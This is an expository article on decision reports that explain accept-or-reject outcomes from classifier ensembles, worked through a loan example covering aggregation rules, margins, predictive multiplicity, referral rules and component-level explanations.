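# Reports that explain an automated accept-or-reject decision made by several classifiers

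## What a decision report is and who reads it

A decision report explains why an automated system accepted or rejected a particular case. It goes to a reviewer, a person who can uphold or overturn the decision. Typical cases are loan applications, card payments and identity documents. Software can sort these in bulk, but a single mistake can still do someone considerable harm.

Suppose an applicant asks a bank for a loan. Three classifiers score the application, and the system combines their scores. The combined score does not meet the bank's cut-off, so the system rejects the application. A loan officer then receives the application and the decision report. She did not build the classifiers and cannot inspect them, but she has to decide whether the rejection stands.

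### From the application to the officer's verdict

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, here loans the borrower will repay and loans the borrower will not, using patterns learned from past cases. It receives the application as a row of features, such as income, amount requested and length of credit history, and returns a score, a number indicating how strongly those features favor one category. In lending, the score is often an estimated probability of default. An ensemble is a group of classifiers, called components, whose outputs the system combines into one. Engineers build ensembles because averaging the outputs of classifiers that make different errors tends to cancel part of the error, which is why *Generating health variables for a synthetic population of Santa Catarina, Brazil* (2026) averages three dissimilar models instead of picking one.

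The system combines the three scores using an aggregation rule, such as a vote or an average. It then applies a threshold, the value of the combined score at which acceptance turns into rejection. This gives the bank a decision but no reasons for it. Explanation engines, which are procedures attached to a component or to the whole system, supply the reasons. They most often output an attribution, a signed number for each feature that measures how far the feature moved the score up or down. If the score is a probability of default, an attribution of +0.08 for the length of the loan means that the length raised the estimated risk by eight percentage points compared with some reference case. Engines attached to three components produce three sets of attributions, which may well conflict, so another procedure has to merge them. Software then puts the report together, often with a narrative that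 gives the reasons in sentences, and the officer reviews it.

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built most of this chain on a public set of 32,581 consumer loan applications. Their five components were four tree-based classifiers and a neural network. Instead of taking a vote, they used stacking, training an additional small network, the meta-learner, on the components' outputs. The threshold was a combined score of 0.362. Two explanation engines, SHAP and LIME, then produced attributions for the system as a whole, and a language model turned the four strongest into two or three sentences. The ensemble caught only six more of the 1,422 defaults in the test data than a tuned random forest, a much simpler model.

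Errors can enter at any step in the chain, but the officer sees only the final report. For example, a clerk might type the applicant's monthly income into the field for annual income. Every component then processes the wrong figure as designed, every engine explains the resulting scores correctly, and the report gives low income as the main reason. The report explains the decision accurately, but the decision is bad because it was based on the wrong income.

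### Who asks what

Whether a system is interpretable depends on who has to interpret it. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, built on this argument by sorting the people around a system by role. Executors make decisions with the system's help, decision-subjects are affected by those decisions, and examiners audit or investigate the system. People cannot be identified as executors by job title alone. In the paper's loan scenario, customer-facing staff only pass on a result whose logic senior colleagues fixed in advance. The officer in the invented case can overturn the rejection, so she is an executor in the full sense.

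A loan officer reading a decision report wants to know whether the decision is right. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which presents an IBM toolkit for explaining models, a loan officer asks why the model recommends approval or denial for this person, and what she can learn from similar people. The toolkit shows her customers with a comparable profile whose repayment records match the model's prediction. These cases illustrate the prediction, but an officer looking for grounds to doubt it would also want to see similar customers whose repayment records contradict it. She asks for reasons so that she can decide whether to let a rejection stand, and reasons that don't help her decide are of little use. She also won't find out later whether she was right to uphold a rejection, because the bank never learns whether the applicant would have repaid.

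The applicant wants to know why the bank refused and what would change the answer, and in many countries the law requires the lender to give at least the reasons. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) lists these questions under "Why Not" and "How to be That" among the questions users ask AI systems. Attributions help explain the refusal but are much less useful for finding out what would change it. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) calls them diagnostic because they describe why an applicant was rated high risk but not which changes would be enough. For that, the applicant needs a counterfactual, a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision. It has to be a change a person can make, which excludes, for example, adding five years to a credit history by next month.

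An auditor checks whether the system behaves properly over many cases, for example whether it follows the bank's lending policy or treats comparable groups alike. Audits usually take place after the decisions have been made, and they require records that the other two readers do not need. Tomsett and colleagues point out that the system must either store each decision with its explanation or be able to regenerate exactly the explanation it gave at the time. An auditor may also want to run altered applications through the system to see what it decides, which requires a working copy of the system as it was at the time.

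*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) lists data science teams as another audience, and historically the main one. They use explanations to find and fix faults in a model. But they can examine the system itself, so they seldom need a report on one decision.

Different readers need different language, which makes it hard for one long report to serve them all. In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026) studied mortgage approval, where a loan officer reviews the machine's recommendation and the consumer then receives the decision with an explanation. They argue that professionals need precise, risk-focused reasons that cite evidence from the file, while consumers need plain, courteous guidance they can act on. When the same language model makes the decision and explains it, rewriting for a new audience can also change the decision.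 Cheng and colleagues report that GPT-5 reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall) of 0.730 with a prompt for experts and 0.771 with a prompt for consumers, so the change of audience must have altered some decisions. To address this, they trained the decision rule and the consumer-friendly tone as separate sets of parameters. With an ensemble and a threshold, rewriting can't change the decision, because it is final before anyone starts writing, though the stated reasons can still differ between versions.

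Secrecy is a harder obstacle. Tomsett and colleagues note that lenders worry that an applicant who understands the system very well may be able to game it. One bank in *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021) had the same worry about its own staff. Its middle-office employees worked with a system that marked mortgages with traffic-light colours, and the bank deliberately withheld detailed insight into the system's workings and results from them. The model was simple, with around ten variables, so explaining it would have been easy. A reviewer in that position can check the mortgage file but not the reasons for the colour it was given.

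Printing every kind of explanation side by side does not solve the problem either. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a credit-limit decision. The participants generally understood what an explanation showed, but when they wanted to know something it did not show, they often inferred an answer from it anyway without noticing. A dashboard with additional explanations did not reliably correct these mistakes. Nine interviews are too few to show how common this is. In a later online study with 316 participants, people became better at recognising unsupported conclusions when a conversational program stated the explanation's limits and supplied a more suitable one. It therefore seems better to give each reader a text that addresses their question and states its own limits than to give every reader all the explanations.

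### One decision and many decisions

Good evidence for the auditor can be nearly useless to the officer. Suppose an audit finds that 95 of every 100 rejections at a bank were sound. That is a good record, but an officer reviewing one rejected file still does not know whether it is among the other five. Conversely, she may find every rejection she reviews defensible and never notice that the system accepts equally risky applicants from a neighbouring district, because she does not see accepted applications. Readers easily confuse evidence about one decision with evidence about the whole system. Xuan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people drew conclusions about a whole model from an explanation of one case.

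A reader cannot tell from a single report whether its reasons are genuine. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) treat an explanation as a region around the case and a simple rule that supposedly matches the system inside that region. For example, an explanation might claim that the system rejects everybody whose income lies in a certain range and whose debts exceed a certain sum. To test this claim, an outsider needs the system's decisions on other applicants in the region, because any rule that gives the right verdict on a single case will pass a test on that case alone. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed grows as the regions shrink. In data with many features, the regions are often so small that this number becomes impractically large. They conclude that an auditor of complex models needs access to the model, because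 decisions and explanations alone are not enough.

The result does not cover explanations based on Shapley values, including SHAP, because they do not fit the definition. The analysis also concerns outsiders who distrust the provider, whereas a loan officer works for the provider, and her bank can test its own reports against its own system. *XAudit* (2022) studies a narrower problem and finds that, if the explanations are counterfactuals, one query can be enough to tell whether a linear classifier is sensitive to a given feature. An ensemble of dissimilar classifiers will rarely be that simple to audit, but explanations of single decisions can evidently reduce the number of queries an audit needs, even where they cannot replace the audit.

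### Fidelity, readability and usefulness

A report can be good in several ways, and developers tend to measure those they can check without a reviewer. In *XABPs*, Fettke, Fournier and colleagues (2025) divide the quality of an explanation into a technical side, which includes fidelity, and a user-centric side, which includes usefulness. For decision reports, the user-centric side needs to be divided further into understanding and usefulness, because an officer can understand a report perfectly and still get no help from it in judging the case.

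Fidelity is the agreement between an explanation and what the system computed. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that established measures of it can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One measure tests whether the score holds up when only the features in the explanation are kept. Another tests whether the score collapses when those features are removed. Suppose an applicant's heavy debts and missed payments would each have been enough for a rejection. An explanation that lists only the debts does well on the first measure, because the debts alone still lead to a rejection. It does badly on the second, because the missed payments still lead to a rejection once the debts are removed. Anyone who certifies a report as faithful should therefore state which measure they used.

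Readability is how easily the intended reader takes in the text and understands it correctly. A report can have either readability or fidelity without the other. A column of seventeen signed numbers may reflect the system closely, but Pratama and Tseng remark that neither loan officers nor applicants read such things. A language model can write a smooth paragraph that gets the numbers wrong.

A report is useful for judging a decision if the officer tells right decisions from wrong ones more often with it than without it. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation can help a decision maker only as far as it lets her verify the recommendation. Their model case is a maze. If the machine claims that a way out exists and highlights the path, anyone can check the claim by tracing the path, however the machine found it. Fok and Weld therefore regard fidelity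 as largely irrelevant to good decisions. That seems too strong for loans. Suppose an applicant's monthly income was entered in the annual field. The officer can catch the error if the report faithfully names income as the main reason and prints the figure, but a report that wrongly named something else would have led her away from it. Fidelity helps her there because she has a payslip to compare with the figure. Without something outside the system to check against, a faithful reason would only describe how the system reached its decision, and she couldn't use it to judge whether the decision was right.

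*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a text of this kind, written by a language model about a rejected applicant in a public German credit dataset. It gives the system's estimated likelihood of credit risk as 70%, against a threshold of 25%, and the main reason as the requested term of 48 months, when approved applicants average around 18. It also lists credit history as a factor in the applicant's favour. The narrative matched the underlying attributions completely in value, sign and rank, and it is easy to follow. It serves the applicant tolerably well, although it suggests requesting a shorter loan without any assurance that one would be approved. A loan officer reading the same text can check that the application asks for 48 months. But the wording could have been identical if the rejection had been a mistake, and she can't learn from it how often the system is wrong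 about long loans, or whether this applicant chose a long term to keep the instalments affordable.

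## How component verdicts become one decision

In the loan example, component A puts the probability that the applicant will default at 0.62, component B at 0.48 and component C at 0.30. With the bank's threshold of 0.5, A alone would reject the application, while B or C alone would accept it. Whether the applicant gets the loan therefore depends on the aggregation rule, which the bank chose before it saw the application.

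### Votes, averages and meta-learners

The simplest rule is a majority vote. Each component compares its score with the threshold and votes for one verdict, and the system adopts the verdict with more votes. If vᵢ is 1 when component i rejects and 0 when it accepts, a system with M components rejects the application when

(v₁ + v₂ + … + v_M) / M > 1/2

The votes on the loan are 1, 0 and 0, which average 1/3, so a majority vote accepts. Voting ignores how close each component came to the opposite verdict, so B's 0.48 counts as a full vote for acceptance, just as 0.01 would have.

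A weighted average keeps that information. Each component has a weight wᵢ, the weights add up to 1, and the system rejects when the weighted sum of the scores pᵢ reaches the threshold t:

s = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_M p_M, reject if s ≥ t

This bank gives A a weight of 0.5, B 0.3 and C 0.2, so the combined score is

s = 0.5 × 0.62 + 0.3 × 0.48 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.310 + 0.144 + 0.060 = 0.514

and the system rejects. A is 0.12 above the threshold and counts for half, which adds 0.060. B is only 0.02 below and takes off 0.006. C is 0.20 below, but with its small weight it takes off only 0.040. That leaves the score 0.014 above the threshold. With equal weights it would have been 0.467, an acceptance. The bank's greater trust in A is what turns this application into a rejection. It may have good grounds for that trust, for example because A has predicted past defaults best, but those grounds concern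 applicants in general and not this one.

Some systems weight votes instead of scores, often by each component's past performance. With the bank's weights, a weighted vote on this loan would be a tie, 0.5 against 0.3 + 0.2, so the outcome would depend on how the programmer had coded ties.

In stacking, engineers don't set the weights by hand. They train a meta-learner on the components' scores for past loans, together with what each borrower did. A common choice is logistic regression:

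s = σ(b + a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + a_M p_M), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so s is again a probability. Training sets the constant b and the coefficients aᵢ, which need not add up to 1. A coefficient can be negative, for example when two components are near duplicates and one mostly corrects the other. A small neural network, which Pratama and Tseng used for their five components, can also learn combinations that no fixed set of weights can express, such as relying on C only when A's score is low. But then the decision report may have no single number to show how much each component counted.

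The meta-learner needs scores for loans that the components did not see in training. A component that had memorised its 10,000 training loans would score them perfectly, so a meta-learner trained on those scores would rely on that component and ignore the others. Yet it would be the worst component for new applicants, because memorised answers are useless for them. Real components memorise less, but nearly all do better on their training data than on new cases, some by much more than others.

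Engineers avoid the problem with out-of-fold predictions. They divide the 10,000 loans into, say, five folds of 2,000, train each component on four folds and use it to score the remaining one. After five rounds, every loan has a score from a version of the component that was not trained on it, and the meta-learner trains on those scores. The engineers then usually retrain each component on all 10,000 loans for live use. The live components therefore differ slightly from the ones that produced the meta-learner's training scores, but this normally does little harm. If the bank uses a weighted average with weights based on past accuracy, it should likewise measure that accuracy on loans the components did not train on.

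### What to record

To reconstruct a decision, an auditor needs the inputs and the rule exactly as they were on the day. Whatever the rule, the bank should store the application's features as the components received them, the version of each component, and each unrounded score. Rounding can make an acceptance look like a rejection. A combined score of 0.4996 is an acceptance, but a log that keeps two decimals would show 0.50, which is a rejection.

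For a majority vote, the record also needs each component's cut-off, since these can differ, the number of votes required, and the treatment of ties. For a weighted average, it needs the weights, the threshold, and whether a score exactly on the threshold counts as a rejection. For stacking, it needs the meta-learner's version and parameters, the order in which the scores enter it, the threshold, and any application features it receives besides the scores. The division into folds is needed to repeat the training, but not to recompute one decision.

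The auditor can recompute the final decision from stored component scores with a pocket calculator. If the bank keeps only the model versions, she has to rerun the old components, which may return different scores on different hardware.

A record can also go wrong when a component fails to answer. Software often deals with this by dropping the missing component and rescaling the remaining weights so that they add up to 1 again. The applicant's verdict would then depend on which server was down:

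| Components that answered | Rescaled weights | Combined score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.514 | reject |
| B and C | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.408 | accept |
| A and C | 0.714, 0.286 | 0.529 | reject |
| A and B | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.568 | reject |

When done deliberately, this calculation is called a leave-one-out analysis, and it shows how much a decision depends on each component. The application is still rejected if only B or only C is removed, but not if A is removed, so in this sense the decision depends on A. An officer who knows this can concentrate on whatever in the application led to A's unfavorable verdict.

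She should not conclude that B and C were irrelevant. Leaving B out barely moves the combined score because B's 0.48 is close to the average of the other two. But if B had returned 0.43, the combined score would have been 0.499 and the system would have accepted. It would also have accepted if C had returned 0.22 or if A had returned 0.59. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing a component, so it can miss cases where a slightly different score from that component would have changed the decision.

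Removing a component from the calculation is harder under stacking. Engineers can't rescale the coefficients of a neural network meta-learner, so they have to either train a new one without the component or give the old one a substitute score, such as the component's average over past loans. The two methods can give different answers, so the report should state which one produced its figures.

### Margin, vote entropy and multiplicity

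The margin is the distance between the combined score and the threshold, which is 0.014 for the combined score of 0.514. For a vote, the margin is the difference between the number of votes for each verdict, which is one here because the vote was two to one. A small margin means a small change in a score or a weight would have reversed the decision. For example, if the bank had given A a weight of 0.45 and C 0.25, the combined score would have been 0.498.

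Vote entropy measures how evenly the components split. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, use a version that runs from 0 to 1:

H = −(r₁ log r₁ + r₂ log r₂ + … + r_K log r_K) / log K

Here K is the number of possible verdicts and rᵢ is the share of components that chose verdict i. Unanimity gives 0 and an even split gives 1. For the loan, with shares of 1/3 and 2/3, the result is 0.918. This number is less precise than it looks, because three components and two verdicts allow only two values, 0 when all agree and 0.918 when one disagrees. Vote entropy is also the same for scores of 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49, where all three components are unsure, as for scores of 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01, where one confidently disagrees with the other two. With so few components, the officer learns more from the three scores than from the vote entropy.

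Unlike margin and vote entropy, which describe the system the bank deployed, predictive multiplicity concerns the systems it could have deployed instead. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) counts a model as competing with a baseline model if its error rate is no more than a chosen tolerance ε above the baseline's. The paper's first measure, ambiguity, is the share of cases for which at least one competing model gives a different verdict from the baseline. Its second, discrepancy, is the largest share of verdicts that would change if a single competing model replaced the baseline.

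They illustrate this with 100 cases in four groups of 25, one for each combination of two yes-or-no features. A case is positive if exactly one of the features is present. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the sum with a threshold, can get at most three of the four groups right. Four linear classifiers do this, each wrong about a different group. All four are 75% accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer any of them. Yet any two disagree on 50 cases, so the discrepancy is 50%. The verdict on every case depends on which classifier is chosen, so the ambiguity is 100%.

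Accuracy limits how often two models can disagree. When there are only two possible verdicts, one model must be wrong in each disagreement, so the models cannot disagree on more cases than they get wrong between them. Marx and colleagues show that the discrepancy is therefore at most twice the baseline model's error rate plus ε, the tolerance for additional error in the other model. If the baseline is wrong about 10% of applicants and the tolerance is one percentage point, switching models can change up to 21% of verdicts. Their main experiment used records from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. A linear model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave conflicting predictions for over 17% of people, and the choice among such models affected the predictions for 44%.

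Disagreement between A, B and C does not by itself establish predictive multiplicity, because the three may differ in accuracy and the bank never intended to deploy C alone. The ensemble with weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 is a better test. If it predicts past defaults as well as the deployed ensemble, one of two equally good systems rejected the applicant and the other would have accepted them. Marx and colleagues discuss a refused loan of this kind and argue that the explanation should come with evidence of conflicting models, because competing models can also produce contradictory explanations, and a lender that presents only one makes the refusal look better founded than it is.

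### When all the components are wrong

A unanimous verdict is reassuring only if the components make different mistakes. If three components each misjudge 10% of applicants and their errors are independent, then on average all three will be wrong together in 1 of every 1,000 applications, and at least two will be wrong in 28. If they all misjudge the same applicants, they will be wrong together in 100 of every 1,000, and the ensemble will be no more accurate than a single component.

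Components trained on the same data tend to fall at the bad end of this range. If the bank recorded some repaid loans as defaults, every component learned from the false labels. If the application form has no field for seasonal work, none of them can take it into account. A lender also learns only whether the people it accepted repay, so all the components are trained on the same selected group of borrowers and may misjudge the same kinds of newcomer. Errors in the application itself also affect all the components. If the annual income field contains a monthly figure, A, B and C may well all reject the applicant by a wide margin.

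Averaging doesn't remove such shared errors, and neither does adding more components of the same kind or retraining the existing ones from different random starting points. A component with different training data or features might reduce them, if it is good enough to include.

### When to send a case to a person

Instead of accepting or rejecting every application, a bank can have the system refer doubtful ones to an officer for a decision. Chow's rule, which comes from early research on character recognition, gives the conditions under which this pays. If a wrong verdict costs 1 and a referral costs d, the system should refer a case when the probability that its better verdict is wrong exceeds d. With a default probability p and two verdicts, that means

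refer if min(p, 1 − p) > d

If either mistake costs the bank 1,000 euros and a review costs 200, then d is 0.2, and the system should refer every application with a score between 0.2 and 0.8. The loan in the example is well within that range. If the system's score is right, this applicant has a 0.486 probability of repaying, so rejecting the application has an expected loss of 486 euros, compared with 200 for a review.

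Wrongly accepting an application and wrongly rejecting one rarely cost the same. Accepting a borrower who defaults can cost far more than refusing one who would have repaid. The system therefore computes the expected cost of accepting, rejecting and referring, and chooses the cheapest option. The threshold between acceptance and rejection depends on these costs, so a threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if the bank considers both mistakes equally expensive.

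Chow's rule is optimal when the scores are true probabilities, that is, when about 514 of every 1,000 applicants with a score of 0.514 go on to default. Combined scores often don't meet this condition. The rule also assumes that the cost of a referral is known, and an accurate estimate has to include the mistakes the officer will make. Finally, the rule depends only on the combined score. With the bank's weights, scores of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.55 combine to 0.15, and so do three scores of 0.15. The system would accept both applicants without a referral, although one component would have rejected the first.

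A bank could instead refer every applicant on whom competing models disagree to a human reviewer. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), which extends the measures of multiplicity from verdicts to risk scores, points out that the referral rate would then equal the ambiguity. On the COMPAS records, people would have to review 44% of cases, which few institutions could afford.

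### A consistency test for ensembles

*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) proposes a referral rule that uses both the margin and the stability of the components. The rule treats the ensemble as a random draw from a large pool of about equally accurate models and estimates whether another draw would have reached the same verdict.

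For a given case x, the system averages the scores of its M components with equal weights and measures the distance of this average from ½. It then generates S slightly altered copies of the case, v₁ to v_S. Each component scores every copy, and the system calculates how far each of these scores differs from the same component's score for the original. The average of these differences is the local variability. Subtracting it from the margin gives the consistency score:

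c(x) = | f̄(x) − ½ | − average of | f_k(x) − f_k(v_j) | over all components k and copies j

If c(x) is at least a cut-off β minus a small allowance, the system decides the case itself. Otherwise it sends the case to a person. (Some formulas in the paper reverse this comparison, but its algorithm refers the low scores.) Variability is included because components can agree about a case that is so close to the boundary between their verdicts that a trivial change to the application would make them disagree.

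Since the variability is never negative, c(x) cannot exceed the margin. With equal weights the loan's margin is 0.033, so the loan would go to the officer under any cut-off above 0.033, however stable the components are. The comparison with the bank's system is loose because Banerjee and colleagues analyse only equally weighted averages and leave weighted ones for later work.

They also prove that if a case is consistent for the pool as a whole, a random ensemble will very probably find it consistent too, with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially as M and S grow. The guarantee is weak for ensembles of practical size. One of the terms subtracted from 1 in the bound is 2·exp(−Mε₁²/8ε₂²), where ε₁ is the allowance and ε₂ is the most that any model's score may differ from the pool's average. With the allowance of 0.01 used in the experiments and a plausible ε₂ of 0.05, this term is about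 1.9 for ten models, so the lower bound on the probability is negative and guarantees nothing. The term falls below 1 only with at least 139 models. Banerjee and colleagues call their bound conservative, and the evidence for the test comes from the experiments.

The experiments covered four datasets. MRPC contains pairs of sentences that may or may not mean the same thing, and SST-2 contains positive and negative film reviews. Adult holds personal data for predicting whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, and Bank Marketing holds client data for predicting whether a client will open a term deposit. The researchers first turned each row of Adult and Bank Marketing into text. For each combination of dataset and model, they trained many copies of a language model that differed only in their random starting points and order of training, and kept 100 whose error rates were within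 three percentage points of the best. They altered cases by adding a small random shift to the model's internal numerical representation rather than by editing the text.

The results cover two ways a referral rule can fail. Audit cost is the share of cases that the system got right but still sent to a person, and audit risk is the share that it got wrong and did not send. The table gives both as percentages of all test cases, added up from the published outcomes for a single model, ensembles of ten and the full pool of 100.

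| Dataset and model | Cost / risk, 1 model | Cost / risk, 10 models | Cost / risk, 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC, BERT | 12.4 / 6.8 | 19.5 / 2.9 | 25.3 / 1.7 |
| MRPC, RoBERTa | 9.9 / 6.1 | 15.1 / 3.2 | 19.6 / 2.7 |
| SST-2, BERT | 10.3 / 3.2 | 14.0 / 2.1 | 18.1 / 1.3 |
| Bank Marketing, T0 | 13.9 / 10.2 | 15.8 / 8.2 | 22.7 / 5.4 |
| Adult, T0 | 15.3 / 8.6 | 17.7 / 6.6 | 23.0 / 5.0 |

Larger ensembles let fewer errors through but refer more correct decisions. On MRPC with BERT, most of the change comes from the first few models, with three already reducing the audit risk from 6.8% to 3.6%. Part of the remaining gap between ten and 100 models probably comes from the allowance, which makes the test slightly more lenient for smaller ensembles.

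Of the four datasets, Bank Marketing is the closest to a loan decision, and the test performs worst on it. An ensemble of ten models is wrong about 186 of 1,000 clients. The test refers 262 clients to a person, including 104 the ensemble got wrong and 158 it got right. The other 82 errors are not referred. Even the full pool of 100 models leaves 54 errors unreferred. Most of these missed errors are cases where models trained on the same data agree on the wrong answer. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that consistency does not imply correctness. They also assume that people always decide referred cases correctly, so the real number of remaining errors would be higher.

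A bank would have to choose β. Banerjee and colleagues raise it as far as they can while keeping the share of referred cases within the ensemble's error rate plus 15 percentage points. According to their outcome figures, the pool of 100 exceeded this limit in all five settings. On MRPC with BERT, it referred 38% of cases, against a limit of about 29%. A bank that plans staffing around such a limit should allow for some referrals above it.

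The altered copies may also contribute little. The researchers measured how well the consistency score predicts disagreement within the pool of 100 using a rank correlation, reported without its sign, which is 1 when two measures put the cases in exactly the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. With ensembles of ten, the consistency score reached 0.859 on Bank Marketing and 0.865 on Adult, while the margin alone reached 0.858 and 0.869. The copies helped more on MRPC with BERT, particularly with five models, where the consistency score reached 0.885 and the margin 0.851. For tabular data like loan applications, a bank could get almost the same ranking from the margin, which takes no extra computation.

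### Do models hesitate where people do?

Referral rules of this kind assume that people would also find the cases hard when models are uncertain. Singh and Pakrashi tested this on images, because some image collections record many people's opinions of each picture. CIFAR-10H has 10,000 test images of animals and vehicles, each labelled by about 51 people. FER+ has 3,572 test images of faces, and up to ten people named the emotion in each. Singh and Pakrashi trained eight image classifiers from three families and compared their uncertainty with the disagreement among the human raters.

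A single model's uncertainty correlated weakly to moderately with human disagreement, with rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+. Disagreement among the eight models, measured by vote entropy, did no better, at 0.315 and 0.421 respectively. All eight models agreed on 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H images and 33.5% of the FER+ images even though the human raters were divided. A rule that refers only cases on which the components disagree would have decided all of these automatically.

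Singh and Pakrashi regard these images as a critical failure, which seems too harsh for CIFAR-10H. With about 51 raters, a single dissenting label makes an image count as disputed, and that label may be a mistake. The models were also wrong about only 8 of the 5,044 images in this group. The problem is more serious for the faces, where the eight models agreed on 1,195 disputed images and were wrong about 103 of them, or 9%.

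"Wrong" here means disagreeing with the majority of raters, because there is no other standard for which emotion a face shows. For a loan, repayment eventually provides an independent standard, at least for the applicants the bank accepts. Two officers may disagree about a clear-cut application, or agree about an applicant who later defaults. The correlations are therefore weak evidence of how well disagreement between credit models would predict mistakes.

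For the FER+ images that divided the human raters, most of the models were wrong on about 36% when the models were also divided and 9% when they were unanimous. A split among the models was therefore a fairly good warning on these images that the majority verdict might be wrong, although it was a poor guide to whether people would disagree.

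## How each component explains its own verdict

The loan officer can recompute the combined score of 0.514 from the component scores, but she also needs to know why A's risk score is 0.62 when C's is 0.30. She can read the reasons directly from a component's rules if the component is simple enough. Otherwise, the bank has to attach an explanation engine.

### Components with readable reasons

Short decision trees are the easiest components to read. Gadzinski and Castello (2022), in *Combining white box models, black box machines and human interventions for interpretable decision strategies*, give an example of a two-question tree for short-term loans. The tree first rejects applicants who have held their current job for five years or less. Of the remaining applicants, it rejects those who have ever defaulted and accepts the rest. A loan officer can follow any verdict through the tree and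 see where it is crude. For example, it rejects an applicant with four years in the job even if they have a spotless record.

A tree this small leaves most of the application unused. An ensemble can use more of it and still give reasons if each component specialises in a property that has a name. *An AI Architecture with the Capability to Explain Recognition Results* (Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou, 2024) describes such an ensemble, built to recognise handwritten characters. Software transforms each image in several ways, each bringing out one property, such as its strokes, corners, endpoints or enclosed regions. Each of ten components receives a different version and votes for one character.

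The system weights each vote by the component's effectiveness, E(j,d), which measures how well component j recognised character d in the training data. The total weight for a character is the sum over the components that voted for it, and its confidence is its share of all the weight:

W(d) = sum of E(j,d) over the components j that voted for d

C(d) = W(d) / sum of W(k) over all characters k that received votes

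The software chooses the character with the highest confidence. For each candidate, it writes a sentence that names the properties behind the votes and describes the confidence as low (under 25%), medium or high (over 75%).

An eleventh component receives the original image. It is more accurate than most of the others, but it has no property to name. Whitten and colleagues therefore also report an explainability figure, which is the share of a character's weight that comes from components with a named property:

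Ex(d) = sum of E(j,d) × X(j) / sum of E(j,d), over the components j that voted for d

The designers themselves set X(j) to 1 for the ten property components and 0 for the eleventh. Each property component is a neural network or a support vector machine (another standard type of classifier), so a sentence that credits the stroke property shows which component voted but not what in the strokes led to its vote.

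### A fully explained mistake

Whitten and colleagues follow one handwritten capital S through the system. The components for circles, crossings, enclosed regions and a combined ellipse-circle property vote for "1". The components for strokes, endpoints, lines and corners vote for "S", as does the unexplained component. One vote goes to "E" and one to "n". The researchers keep these votes fixed and change only the measure of effectiveness.

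The first measure is recall, the share of a character's true examples that a component correctly identifies. Weighted by recall, the four votes for "1" add up to 0.9954 + 0.9850 + 0.9954 + 0.9996, or 3.975. The five votes for "S" add up to 3.346, and the remaining two to 0.368. The system reads the letter as "1" because "1" has 51.7% of the total weight and "S" has 43.5%. All four votes for "1" came from property components, so the wrong answer has an explainability of 100%. The correct answer would have had 72.4%.

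| Measure of effectiveness | Confidence in "1" | Confidence in "S" | Explainability of "1" | Explainability of "S" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 51.7% | 43.5% | 100% | 72.4% |
| Accuracy | 28.8% | 51.0% | 100% | 79.8% |
| Combined measure | 7.7% | 86.9% | 100% | 64.9% |

Recall is misleading here because it ignores false alarms. The enclosed-region component caught practically every "1" in the training data, but it did so by labeling about two thirds of all characters "1", and only about 3% of those labels were correct. A report that gives the enclosed region as a reason for reading "1" describes the computation accurately, but that reason is almost worthless as evidence that the character is a "1".

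Accuracy also counts the characters a component correctly rules out, and with accuracy as the weight, the system reads "S". But when each character is rare, a poor component can still have high accuracy. Whitten and colleagues dropped one property component that answered "1" for nearly every digit. Its accuracy for most of the other digits was still about 90%, because about 90% of the images did not show the digit being tested. The combined measure, E_PARS, multiplies precision, accuracy, recall and specificity (the share of other characters correctly ruled out), so a component has to do well on all four to get a large weight. E_PARS gives the correct answer the most confidence and the least explainability.

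A fully explained verdict can therefore be wrong. The explainability formula does not take correctness into account, so a score of 100% is not a sign of reliability. *An AI Architecture with the Capability to Classify and Explain Hardware Trojans* (Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou, 2024) adapts the method to find malicious circuits hidden in computer chips. Of the three verdicts it works through, the one with the highest explainability, 47.2%, was a false alarm.

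The unexplained component makes the character system more accurate. With the combined measure and neural networks as components, it raised accuracy from 95.5% to 97.6% on MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits, and from 71.7% to 77.4% on EMNIST, which also has letters. With support vector machines, it raised accuracy on EMNIST from 75.9% to 81.0%. The published comparison has no results for the unexplained component alone, so it does not show whether adding the ten property components improves accuracy.

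### Trees that do not share features

The property components have names, but their inner workings are hidden. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) instead restricts an ensemble of decision trees so that a reviewer can read the whole calculation. In an ordinary boosted ensemble, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and the same feature can appear in dozens of trees with different cut-offs. This makes the sum of the trees hard to read, even though each tree is readable on its own.

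Krishnamoorthy's method first builds a limited list of candidate features, including simple combinations of two original features. It then grows up to ten small trees, and once a tree has used an original feature, no later tree may use it. This is what "source-disjoint" means. Finally, the method discards the values the trees were built with and estimates all of them again in a single regression, which sets many to zero. The log-odds of the outcome, a rescaled probability, are then a plain sum:

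F(x) = constant + one coefficient from each tree + coefficients for features used outside the trees

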